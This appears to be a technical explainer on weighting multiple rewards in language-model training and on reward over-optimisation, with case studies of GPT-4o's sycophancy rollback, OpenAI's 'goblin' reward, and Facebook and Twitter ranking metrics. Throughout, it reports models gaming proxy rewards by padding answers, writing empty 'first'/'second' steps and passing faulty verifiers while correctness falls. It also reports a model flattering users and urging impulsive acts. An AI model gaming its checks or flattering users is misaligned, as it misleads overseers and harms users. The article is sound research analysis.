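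Ensembles can't detect errors that all their members make. Dai, Chen and colleagues, citing work by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, note that reward models may make consistent errors on responses unlike their training data, so an ensemble reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. Coste and colleagues trained the five models in each ensemble from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons, varying only the starting values of one added layer and the order of the data. If those comparisons favoured long answers, all five models would probably learn to overrate padding. They might score a padded answer 6.0, 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.0, and a pessimistic rule would barely lower its score. Training the members on different data or from different pretrained models might help, as long as the annotators don't share the bias.

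### Where the thresholds come from

A developer can't set any of these limits from the proxies alone. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested needs at least some access to the true objective. Estimating the angle θ or the correlation r requires it too. Even with ensembles, Coste and colleagues used the gold model's scores to choose the best KL penalty for each method and the best multiple of the variance. In practice, a developer would have to pay for human ratings instead. The number of ratings needn't be huge, since Moskovitz and colleagues recovered much the same surface with five evaluations per run as with twenty.

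A threshold can also become outdated if the developer retrains the reward model. An ordinary reward model's scores may shift by a constant, so a threshold of 2.0 on the old model may correspond to 5.0 on the new one. Safe RLHF's cost model is partly protected from this because the safety labels fix the position of zero.

Changes in the policy are harder to handle. Suppose mathematicians find the model's working clearest at about 600 tokens, and the developer holds the average length there. If the model later learns to explain the same steps clearly in 300 tokens, an equality constraint will make it pad its answers. Or the model may keep writing 600 tokens but switch to an unreadable shorthand. The length score would then stay on target, so the developer could not detect the change from the score or its multiplier and would have to ask the mathematicians again.

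## Do weights that change during training prevent over-optimisation?

Changing the weights during training can stop an easy reward from crowding out a hard one, but it can't fix a faulty reward. The Lagrange multipliers that hold each proxy near a threshold are one kind of changing weight. Other rules need no thresholds because they calculate the weights during training from gradients, recent scores or the Pareto front so far. The developer doesn't have to find the proxy points first, but the calculation then makes no reference to the true objective.

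*DORB* (2020) used a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options works best by trying them, to choose which reward to optimise at each step.

### Following the gradients

Each reward has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that reward fastest. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) weights the gradients g₁, …, g_K so that their combination is as short as possible:

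minimise ‖c₁g₁ + … + c_K g_K‖², where the weights c can't be negative and add up to 1.

If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small enough step along it improves every reward. If it is zero, the policy is Pareto stationary and training stops.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use gradients differently. They calculate the influence of each reward,

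I_i = g_i · (g₁ + … + g_K),

then multiply its weight by e^(τI_i), where τ sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. A reward has a high influence if its own gradient is long or if improving it also improves the others.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (6, 0) for brevity and (−1, 1) for correctness. The table shows how fast each reward changes at the start of a step, with τ = 0.05 and equal starting weights for the influence rule.

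| Rule | Weight on brevity | Weight on correctness | Change in brevity | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | +15.0 | −2.0 |
| MGDA | 0.16 | 0.84 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Influence, after one update | 0.85 | 0.15 | +29.5 | −4.8 |

In this conflict, MGDA moves weight to correctness, which has the shorter gradient, while the influence rule moves it to brevity, which has the longer one. Neither calculation includes the developer's view of which reward matters more.

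MGDA gives more weight to objectives with small gradients, which can also stop training too early. If a model always gives short wrong answers, its brevity score can't rise any further, so the gradient for brevity is zero. MGDA can then make the combined gradient zero by putting all the weight on brevity, and training stops before the model has learned to answer correctly.

MGDA takes a lot of computation for language models because it needs a separate gradient over billions of parameters for each reward. PAMA, the method from He and Maghsudi that aims for a Pareto stationary point, replaces these gradients with advantages, which are single numbers. It sets negative advantages to zero and then finds the weighted average closest to zero, which is the smallest advantage. If a developer applies this to one response at a time, a response with advantages of 1.2 for brevity and 0.3 for correctness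 counts as 0.3, and a response that is below average on either reward counts as zero.

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with fixed weights and with MGDA-UB, a version of MGDA that needs less computation and was developed for training one network on several tasks. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing long, positive film reviews, a larger GPT-2 for long, funny responses, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for long, harmless ones. PAMA did best each time. MGDA-UB was no better than fixed weights in the first experiment, declined on both rewards in the second and oscillated in the third.

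These experiments provide little evidence about over-optimisation, because one of the two rewards was always for length and the scores came from the training rewards. PAMA also lost its advantage when Lu and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and used it to train a model on mathematics. The model solved 34–38% of problems, compared with 76–84% with fixed weights, and its responses averaged more than 1,900 tokens, close to the 2,048-token limit. The original code was not public, so the rebuilt version may have differed in some important way.

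### Rewarding a larger Pareto front

Lu and colleagues' second method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor that depends on progress. After each training step, the program:

1. scores the model on a validation set;
2. calculates how much hypervolume these scores add to the Pareto front of earlier checkpoints;
3. multiplies every reward in the next step by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(hypervolume gain);
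4. adds the new scores to the stored front if the gain was positive.

The factor is 0.5 when the model adds nothing to the Pareto front and about 0.65 for a gain of 0.1, and it always stays below 2. Lu and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.5 because a factor of zero led to longer and worse responses.

This method never changes how much one reward counts relative to another. With standard GRPO, the factor should have almost no effect, because the normalisation cancels any number that multiplies every reward in a group, so it could matter only through other terms, such as a KL penalty. With algorithms that don't rescale rewards in this way, the factor makes the model learn faster from steps that follow an expansion of the front.

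### Results on mathematics

Lu and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using the Math500 problem set. They trained it with GRPO and two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. They rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity, with weights, in that order, of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) in the accuracy-focused setting, equal weights in the balanced one and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) in the efficiency-focused one. Each table cell gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on the Pareto front.

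| Algorithm and weights | Fixed weights alone | With the hypervolume factor |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
| REINFORCE, accuracy-focused | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 | 0.805 / 827 / 0.988 |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 | 0.788 / 837 / 0.978 |
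| REINFORCE, efficiency-focused | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.790 / 618 / 1.000 |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

The hypervolume factor improved all three averages in four of the nine comparisons, while fixed weights did better on at least one measure in the other five. If the factor cancels out in GRPO, the differences in the first three rows are probably mostly random variation between runs, and they are as large as most of the differences in the other rows. For REINFORCE, Lu and colleagues ran each setting three times and reported the run that converged fastest, which makes chance differences harder to rule out.

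The influence rule looked stronger. With GRPO, it matched the best fixed weights on accuracy (0.836) while using 650 tokens instead of 831 or more, and it had the highest clarity score. With REINFORCE, it did best on all three measures. With RLOO, its responses were shorter and clearer than those from every fixed setting, but the efficiency-focused weights were more accurate (0.830 against 0.820). The influence rule also needed about six fewer training steps on average to reach its Pareto front. However, its runs averaged 24 hours on eight processors, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume runs.

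For two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter responses had lower accuracy, and both methods gave limited gains. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models either had little left to learn or lacked the capacity to improve on every objective.

The three scores came from simple rules. The clarity rule checked for steps marked by words such as "first" and "second", and the conciseness rule compared each response's length with the average length of earlier ones. A model could get full marks for clarity by writing "first" and "second" in front of meaningless steps. Lu and colleagues tested the models on the same three measures, so a better Pareto front could mean better responses or better exploitation of the rules. The experiment therefore can't show whether changing the weights reduced over-optimisation.

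### Raising the weight of lagging rewards

The most intuitive rule gives more weight to whichever reward has the lowest score. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) give this rule a mathematical basis in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The goal is a policy whose lowest average score on any reward is as high as possible. For each set of weights that add up to 1, there is a highest weighted sum that a policy can achieve. Park and colleagues search for the weights that minimise this highest sum, and prove that the minimum equals the best achievable worst score. The search moves weight from high-scoring rewards to low-scoring ones because this reduces the sum.

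Other rules use different signals to change the weights. One version of DRBO, a method from 2025, gives more weight to low-scoring rewards, and another gives more to rewards that have recently improved. *DVAO* (2026) adapts the weights to the variance of each reward, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts effort away from rewards the model has already mastered.

AMRP, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose for the collapse into tidy wrong answers, combines three signals. The program tracks each reward's running average μ_i, its standard deviation σ_i and the latest change in its running average, Δ_i. If m is the mean of the running averages, the signals are:

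- shortfall: S_i = ln(1 + e^(k_s(m − μ_i))), which is high when a reward lags behind the others;
- volatility: V_i = 1 + λσ_i/μ_i, which is high when its scores vary a lot for their size (a tiny constant prevents division by zero);
- progress: P_i = ln(1 + e^(−k_pΔ_i)), which is high when a reward has stalled or is falling.

Each weight is proportional to S_i × V_i × P_i, and the weights average 1. The constants k_s, λ and k_p set how strongly the rule responds to each signal.

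Suppose format and length average 0.9, accuracy averages 0.2, and the rule uses only the shortfall signal with k_s = 5. The mean of the three is 0.667. The shortfall is ln(1 + e^(−1.17)) ≈ 0.27 for format and for length, and ln(1 + e^(2.33)) ≈ 2.43 for accuracy. Scaling these to average 1 gives weights of about 0.27, 0.27 and 2.45. If the rewards are all 0 or 1, adding the volatility signal moves the weights further, to about 0.14, 0.14 and 2.73.

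With the first set of weights, a tidy wrong answer scores 0.55 out of 3, down from 2 with equal weights. In the earlier example of hard problems, a full attempt now has to finish more than 18% of the time, rather than two-thirds, to score higher on average than a quick guess.

### What AMRP improved

The table gives Yuan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. All scores are out of 100.

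| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP was 23 points more accurate than fixed weights, but its plain average was almost 9 points lower. A developer who ranked the models by that average would reject the most accurate one. Both versions of DRBO dominated fixed weights, but neither AMRP nor fixed weights dominated the other. AMRP's advantage depends on the judgement that accuracy matters much more than format and length. Most developers would share that judgement, but the equal weights didn't reflect it.

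AMRP's gains were smaller with another model and with other training algorithms. DeepSeek-Math-7B reached an accuracy of 18.6 with AMRP and 15.9 with fixed weights. The Qwen model's accuracy rose from 52.5 with fixed weights to 57.2 with AMRP under GDPO, and from 54.3 to 57.8 under PPO. Most of the 23-point gain with GRPO therefore came from fixing a failure that GDPO and PPO largely avoided even with fixed weights.

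These are single runs on small test sets. AIME contributes a third of the average but has only 30 distinct problems. Yuan and colleagues ran each one 32 times, but always chose the most probable token, so the repeats add little information. Treating each problem as one observation gives the average accuracy a standard error of about 3.4 points. The collapse with fixed weights is far too large to be chance, but AMRP's lead of 4.8 points over the untrained model is less certain. The claim that AMRP needs all three signals is also less certain, since removing any one of them lowered the average by between 3.6 and 4.5 points.

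On ELI5 questions, which required citations, the correctness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had fallen with fixed weights, rose from 21.7 to 65.3 with AMRP. The Qwen model's score rose only from 22.2 to 23.5. The same automatic scorer supplied both the training reward and the test result, so the Llama model may have learned to give better answers or only to score higher. Human ratings of the answers would help to show which.

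### Would better fixed weights do as well?

Yuan and colleagues tried only one set of fixed weights that favoured accuracy (1.5, 0.75 and 0.75), and it was much less lopsided than the 2.45, 0.27 and 0.27 in the worked example. They didn't test more lopsided fixed weights, so it isn't clear how much of AMRP's gain came from changing the weights and how much came from putting most of the weight on accuracy.

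In Lu and colleagues' two experiments, the influence rule's advantage over fixed weights depends on which fixed-weight results it is compared with. When they tested the rule, they changed the learning-rate schedule from the earlier experiment, removed the KL penalty from the reward and disabled a limit on the size of updates. Under these settings, fixed weights with GRPO produced responses of 831 to 861 tokens, compared with 650 for the influence rule. But under the earlier settings, the efficiency-focused fixed weights had already achieved an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as the influence rule's 0.836, 650 and 0.980. Tuning the training settings may therefore matter as much as adapting the weights. With REINFORCE, the influence rule was more accurate than any of the fixed weights in the earlier experiment, but its responses were much longer.

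The case for adaptive weights is stronger when nobody can find good fixed ones, as with the reward for negative answers in Li and colleagues' experiments on their smaller model. Adaptive weights could also save a developer from testing a grid of fixed settings, even if the best of those would have done as well.

### When the lagging reward is faulty

A weight that changes during training is still applied to a proxy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to satisfy an imperfect test. The share of responses that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. An adaptive rule that tracked only the pass rate would reduce the weight on the test as if the model had almost mastered correctness. But by then nearly every response passes, so the test gives GRPO almost nothing to learn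 from at any weight.

Reducing a proxy's weight earlier in training might help if the proxy is reliable at moderate scores but misleading near its maximum. Rules that give more weight to lagging rewards do this automatically, so they can slow over-optimisation of the rewards that rise first. But they also increase the optimisation pressure on any reward that stays low, and a reward may stay low because its scoring procedure is wrong.

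For example, suppose careful responses average 0.9 for correctness, 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for clarity, because the clarity checker detects only words such as "first" and "second". Responses padded with these words average 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The table shows the total reward for each kind of response when AMRP uses only its shortfall signal.

| Weights on correctness, brevity and clarity | Careful response | Padded response |
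|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Adaptive, while nearly all responses are careful: 0.27, 0.27, 2.45 | 0.98 | 2.67 |
| Adaptive, once nearly all responses are padded: 1.43, 1.43, 0.14 | 2.60 | 1.28 |

Equal weights favour careful responses throughout. The adaptive rule at first strongly favours padded ones, because the faulty checker makes clarity look like the model's greatest weakness. As padding spreads, correctness and brevity fall, and the rule shifts weight back to them. The two kinds of response earn the same total when about half are padded, so training would settle near that point or swing around it.

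The shift back limits the damage, whereas a fixed heavy weight on clarity would produce padding every time. But the adaptive rule still produces a failure that equal weights would have avoided. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP doesn't validate the rewards, and that biases in a reward model or automatic evaluator can still affect the result. They didn't test AMRP with a deliberately faulty reward, and such a test would show how often this problem arises in practice.

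### Chasing a moving target

Weights that depend on the policy's scores also change the policy, which changes the scores. Park and colleagues give an example where this could prevent the policy from settling. One action earns (3, 0) on two rewards, another earns (0, 3) and a third earns (1, 1). To make its lower average score as high as possible, the policy must choose each of the first two actions half the time, which gives 1.5 on both rewards. With the correct weights of one half each, the first two actions tie, as the thorough and terse policies did. If the policy settles on one of them and a rule raises the weight of the neglected reward even slightly, the best policy switches entirely to the other action. The rule then raises the weight of the reward that is now neglected, and the best policy switches back.

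Their solution is to add a bonus for acting at random, which, like a KL penalty, makes the policy change gradually with the weights. In the example, a bonus of strength 0.1 leads the policy to choose each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time. A stronger bonus of 0.5 reduces this to 42% each, and the policy chooses the inferior third action the rest of the time.

Changing the weights can also make the size of the updates vary from one step to the next, even if the model's responses don't change. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that new weights change the mean and spread that GRPO uses to calculate advantages. He and Maghsudi's MGDA-UB runs oscillated, which shows that instability can occur in practice, though their fixed-weight run was also unstable.

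Smoothing reduces the problem. AMRP uses running averages, and in Yuan and colleagues' tests, changing the weights every step or every eight steps made little difference (average accuracy stayed between 58.3 and 60.7). Lu and colleagues prove that under their influence rule, the ratio between any two weights stays within a fixed bound if the gradients are bounded and the adjustment steps shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. This prevents the rule from driving any weight to zero, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy. As the steps shrink, the weights also respond less to problems that appear late in training.

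### Whose priorities do the weights express?

A rule that gives more weight to lagging rewards treats every shortfall as equally urgent. This suits a developer who wants to treat several groups of users fairly, which is why Park and colleagues chose the max–min aim. It makes less sense when rewards differ in importance or in the highest score the model can achieve. For example, a model may be able to get the format right every time but solve only a third of the problems. AMRP would then keep most of the weight on accuracy, as most developers would want. If the harder reward were for humour, AMRP would keep most of the weight on humour, even if the developer thought it less important.

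There is no agreement on which rewards should get more weight. DRBO's two versions use almost opposite signals, and each did better on some tasks. The version that favours recently improved rewards was more accurate on mathematics with the Qwen model (51.2 against 43.5). The version that favours low-scoring rewards had a higher combined score for correctness and citations with both the Qwen model (57.6 against 44.8) and the Llama model (66.1 against 47.9).

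The influence rule has a different bias. It favours rewards that push the model in the same direction, because they increase each other's influence. Lu and colleagues found that training for accuracy alone and clarity alone produced similar models, whereas training for conciseness alone produced a different one. In the full training runs, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. If a developer had included two overlapping measures of length, the weight might have shifted towards conciseness instead.

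Developers can build their own priorities into an adaptive rule. Throughout training, Yuan and colleagues multiplied AMRP's weight on accuracy by 1.5 and its other weights by 0.75. Average accuracy was 60.2, compared with 60.7 without these multipliers, so they made no measurable difference in this case. The shortfall signal can already give accuracy nine times the weight of format, so doubling accuracy's relative weight adds little. *What to Edit Next* (2026), on a system that suggests image edits, lets only the weights on length and diversity change during training and keeps the other three fixed.

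Even with these precautions, the final weights don't record how much of one quality the developer was willing to give up for another. Fixed weights are an imperfect record too, because GRPO's normalisation changes their effect, but they stay the same during training. Changing weights also make the combined reward hard to interpret. In the AMRP example, average scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a combined reward of 2.0 with equal weights and 0.98 with the adapted ones, although the model's behaviour is identical. A developer has to follow the separate scores to know whether anything has improved.

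### Adaptive weights or a gate?

Yuan and colleagues report that adaptive weights repair the collapse into easy rewards, while Li and colleagues report that reweighting with fixed weights only delays it and recommend their gated rule. Their results conflict less than their recommendations do, because Yuan and colleagues also found fixed weights inadequate. It remains an open question whether weights that keep adapting can replace a gate.

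In Li and colleagues' Lagrangian runs, lowering the side reward's weight after the collapse didn't undo it, which gives some reason for doubt. AMRP starts adapting earlier, so it might prevent the collapse.

GRPO's normalisation is another problem for AMRP, because lowering the format and length weights together has no effect in groups with no correct response. Li and colleagues calculated an extreme case in which training still favoured the side reward when its weight was a thousandth of the main reward's. With the constants that Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics, AMRP can't reduce the side reward's weight below roughly a five-hundredth of the main reward's when scores are steady, so it would probably fail in that case. AMRP worked for Yuan and colleagues, which suggests that their training was less extreme and produced enough correct answers for the weights to matter.

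Several other projects support gating. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent trained with a small reward for format. When the format reward counted for every answer, the format score rose while correctness fluctuated without clearly improving. When it counted only for correct answers, both scores rose. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training models on one or a few processors, describes a search agent whose linear reward collapsed and recommends a correctness gate to fix this.

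Gates can also fail. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained reasoning models to use fewer tokens, and every setting that penalised the length of wrong answers as well as correct ones eventually collapsed. Penalising length only in correct answers prevented this, and one run kept 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens. But the paper concludes that this restriction does not guarantee stability, because the model can still degenerate by chance.

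Yuan and colleagues didn't use a gate as a baseline, and their scores aren't comparable with Li and colleagues'. One group allowed 3,000 tokens for a mathematics problem and the other 512, which greatly changes the incentive to guess. A direct comparison would need to test both remedies with the same model, problems and token limit, and run each several times.

For now, a developer who knows which reward should come first has good reason to try a gate, since it makes that priority explicit and doesn't depend on which score is lagging. Adaptive weights have a clearer role when no single reward should come first, as with helpfulness, correctness and coherence in general conversation. Yuan and colleagues also tested AMRP on those three rewards, and it beat fixed weights by only about half a point out of 100 on both models, as scored by the same reward model used to train them.

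## What happened when live products changed their mix of metrics?

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update that it had started releasing four days earlier. The update had made the model flatter people, and one of its changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Facebook had a similar problem years earlier, after it began counting an angry reaction to a post as worth five likes. Both companies used a signal from their users as a proxy for what those users wanted.

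### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to the model, GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning combines reward signals from several sources. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The April update added the thumbs ratings as a further signal. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations, used fresher data and made other adjustments.

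A thumbs-down is informative because it usually means that something went wrong with an answer, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the balance towards flattery. A weighted sum can easily behave like this. OpenAI gives no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that favour agreeable answers give them 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that two changes each move 20% of the total weight to the agreeable signals. With either change alone,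 the frank answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so a developer who tested them separately would find no problem. With both changes, which move 40% of the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. Its offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing the results with those of the old one, and users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good test results against the testers' unease and decided to launch the model.

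The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because the update had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use those ratings along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Testing the update on new users could confirm that people gave a thumbs-up more often, but not that the answers were better for them. The testers' impressions, which turned out to be right, were the only evidence in the review that clearly came from outside the metrics.

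The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's two accounts stress different causes. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In it, OpenAI promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The second, from 2 May, puts more emphasis on the interaction between changes and on the failure of the review. The explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. OpenAI needs a better signal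 if short-term feedback is a poor proxy, but if the combination of changes was at fault, even a good signal could cause the same problem by diluting another one.

Most of the changes that OpenAI announced concern the decision to launch:

- Problems with behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
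- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Release notes will describe known limitations, even for updates that the company expects to be subtle.

These measures make it easier to stop a bad model, but they don't make the combined reward any better at producing a good one.

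### A reward for nerdiness

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a stranger case, which OpenAI had traced much more thoroughly. It involved a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality that was supposed to be playful and wise. The reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, though no evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

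The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The model was instructed to use playful language in this personality, which could explain part of the difference. To check the reward itself, the investigators compared responses to the same task from the training run that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned them.

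OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company thinks the habit spread to responses written without the instructions and that its training pipeline then reinforced it. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for later training. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with an unexpected number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

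OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool.

Overusing the word "goblin" does little harm, but the case shows that a reward can affect behaviour well outside the setting where the developer applies it. A low weight or a narrow scope may therefore not limit the effects of a faulty reward. The problem also took months to diagnose, even though words are easy to count, and flattery is much harder to measure.

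### Facebook's points for reactions

Facebook's formula ranked posts that people had already written, so a change of weights could take effect without retraining a language model. In late 2017, users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Metz, drawing on internal documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that the company planned that December to rebuild its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", a metric that gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and other responses. According to Gizmodo, the stated aim was to prioritise personal connections.

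Facebook's emoji reactions (such as "love", "haha", "sad" and "angry") already counted for five times as much as a "like". Most of what the public knows about this weighting comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021, and from the Washington Post's reporting on them. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* dates the weighting to 2017, while Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* dates it to the launch of the reactions a year or so earlier. Facebook reasoned that someone who picks an emoji has responded more strongly than someone who clicks "like". An employee warned early on that the weighting could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

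The weight given to angry reactions could change which post scores higher. Suppose a family photograph gets 300 likes, an inflammatory article gets 120 likes and 50 angry reactions, and the formula adds up points, with one point per like. If an angry reaction is worth five likes, the article beats the photograph by 370 to 300. At a weight of 1.5 the article scores 195, and at zero it scores 120, so the photograph scores higher in both cases.

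It was also unclear what an angry reaction meant. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked. Anyone who followed that advice gave a post they disliked as many points as five likes would.

By 2019, according to Platformer, Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A proposal that year to reduce the weight of the reactions failed at the last moment. In 2020, The Hill reports, Facebook cut the weight of the emoji reactions to 1.5 likes. It later cut the angry reaction to zero but kept a higher weight for "love" and "sad". *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022) reports that users then saw less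 misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 to say that divisive posts were spreading best under the new ranking, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. One BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti blamed the whole overhaul of the ranking, and the angry reaction was only one part of that. Facebook's staff had similar concerns about reshares. An internal memo described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, according to the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body with its own dispute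 with Facebook.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that the ranking changes were to blame for the world's divisions, which he said had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at the company, conceded to the Washington Post that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the press coverage. The fivefold weight applied to every reaction except "like", and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", the rarest reaction. The formula therefore gave far more points in total for love than for anger. This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger. The problem remains, though, because ranking depends on which posts collect the points, and a reaction that is rare across the site can still be common on the posts that do the most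 harm.

### Auditing Twitter from outside

The evidence about Facebook comes from leaked fragments, but independent researchers have compared Twitter's (now X's) ranking with an alternative and asked users about the results. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American users recruited in February 2023. At about that time, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The ranking had succeeded by the company's own metric, since internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with it than with a plain list of the newest tweets.

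For each participant, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown, hiding them as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Only this order was random, although the study is sometimes called a randomised audit. The study compares each person's ratings of the two sets, not groups of people who had used different feeds. Participants could take part up to four times, and the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) counts 1,730 usable responses.

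The table gives the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Authors' hostility to their political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
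| Readers' opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to proxies. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices when averaged over all tweets, but preferred the newest tweets when the subject was politics. A company that surveyed its users but tracked only the overall average would have concluded that engagement was a weak but usable proxy, and missed that optimising for it gave users political tweets they liked less.

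Some of the other differences are harder to interpret. The researchers scored non-political tweets as zero for partisanship and hostility, so the figures of 0.24 could reflect more political tweets as well as angrier ones. The readers' own politics may also have influenced their ratings, although GPT-4's labels gave broadly similar results.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. Participants had said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, and the researchers scored each answer 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were happier than those in the engagement feed, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

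But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People's stated preferences are a proxy too, and a feed that maximised them might leave its users more comfortable but no better informed about those who disagree with them. The researchers also tried a lexicographic ranking, which put stated preferences first and used low hostility only to break ties. Compared with breaking ties at random, this sharply reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

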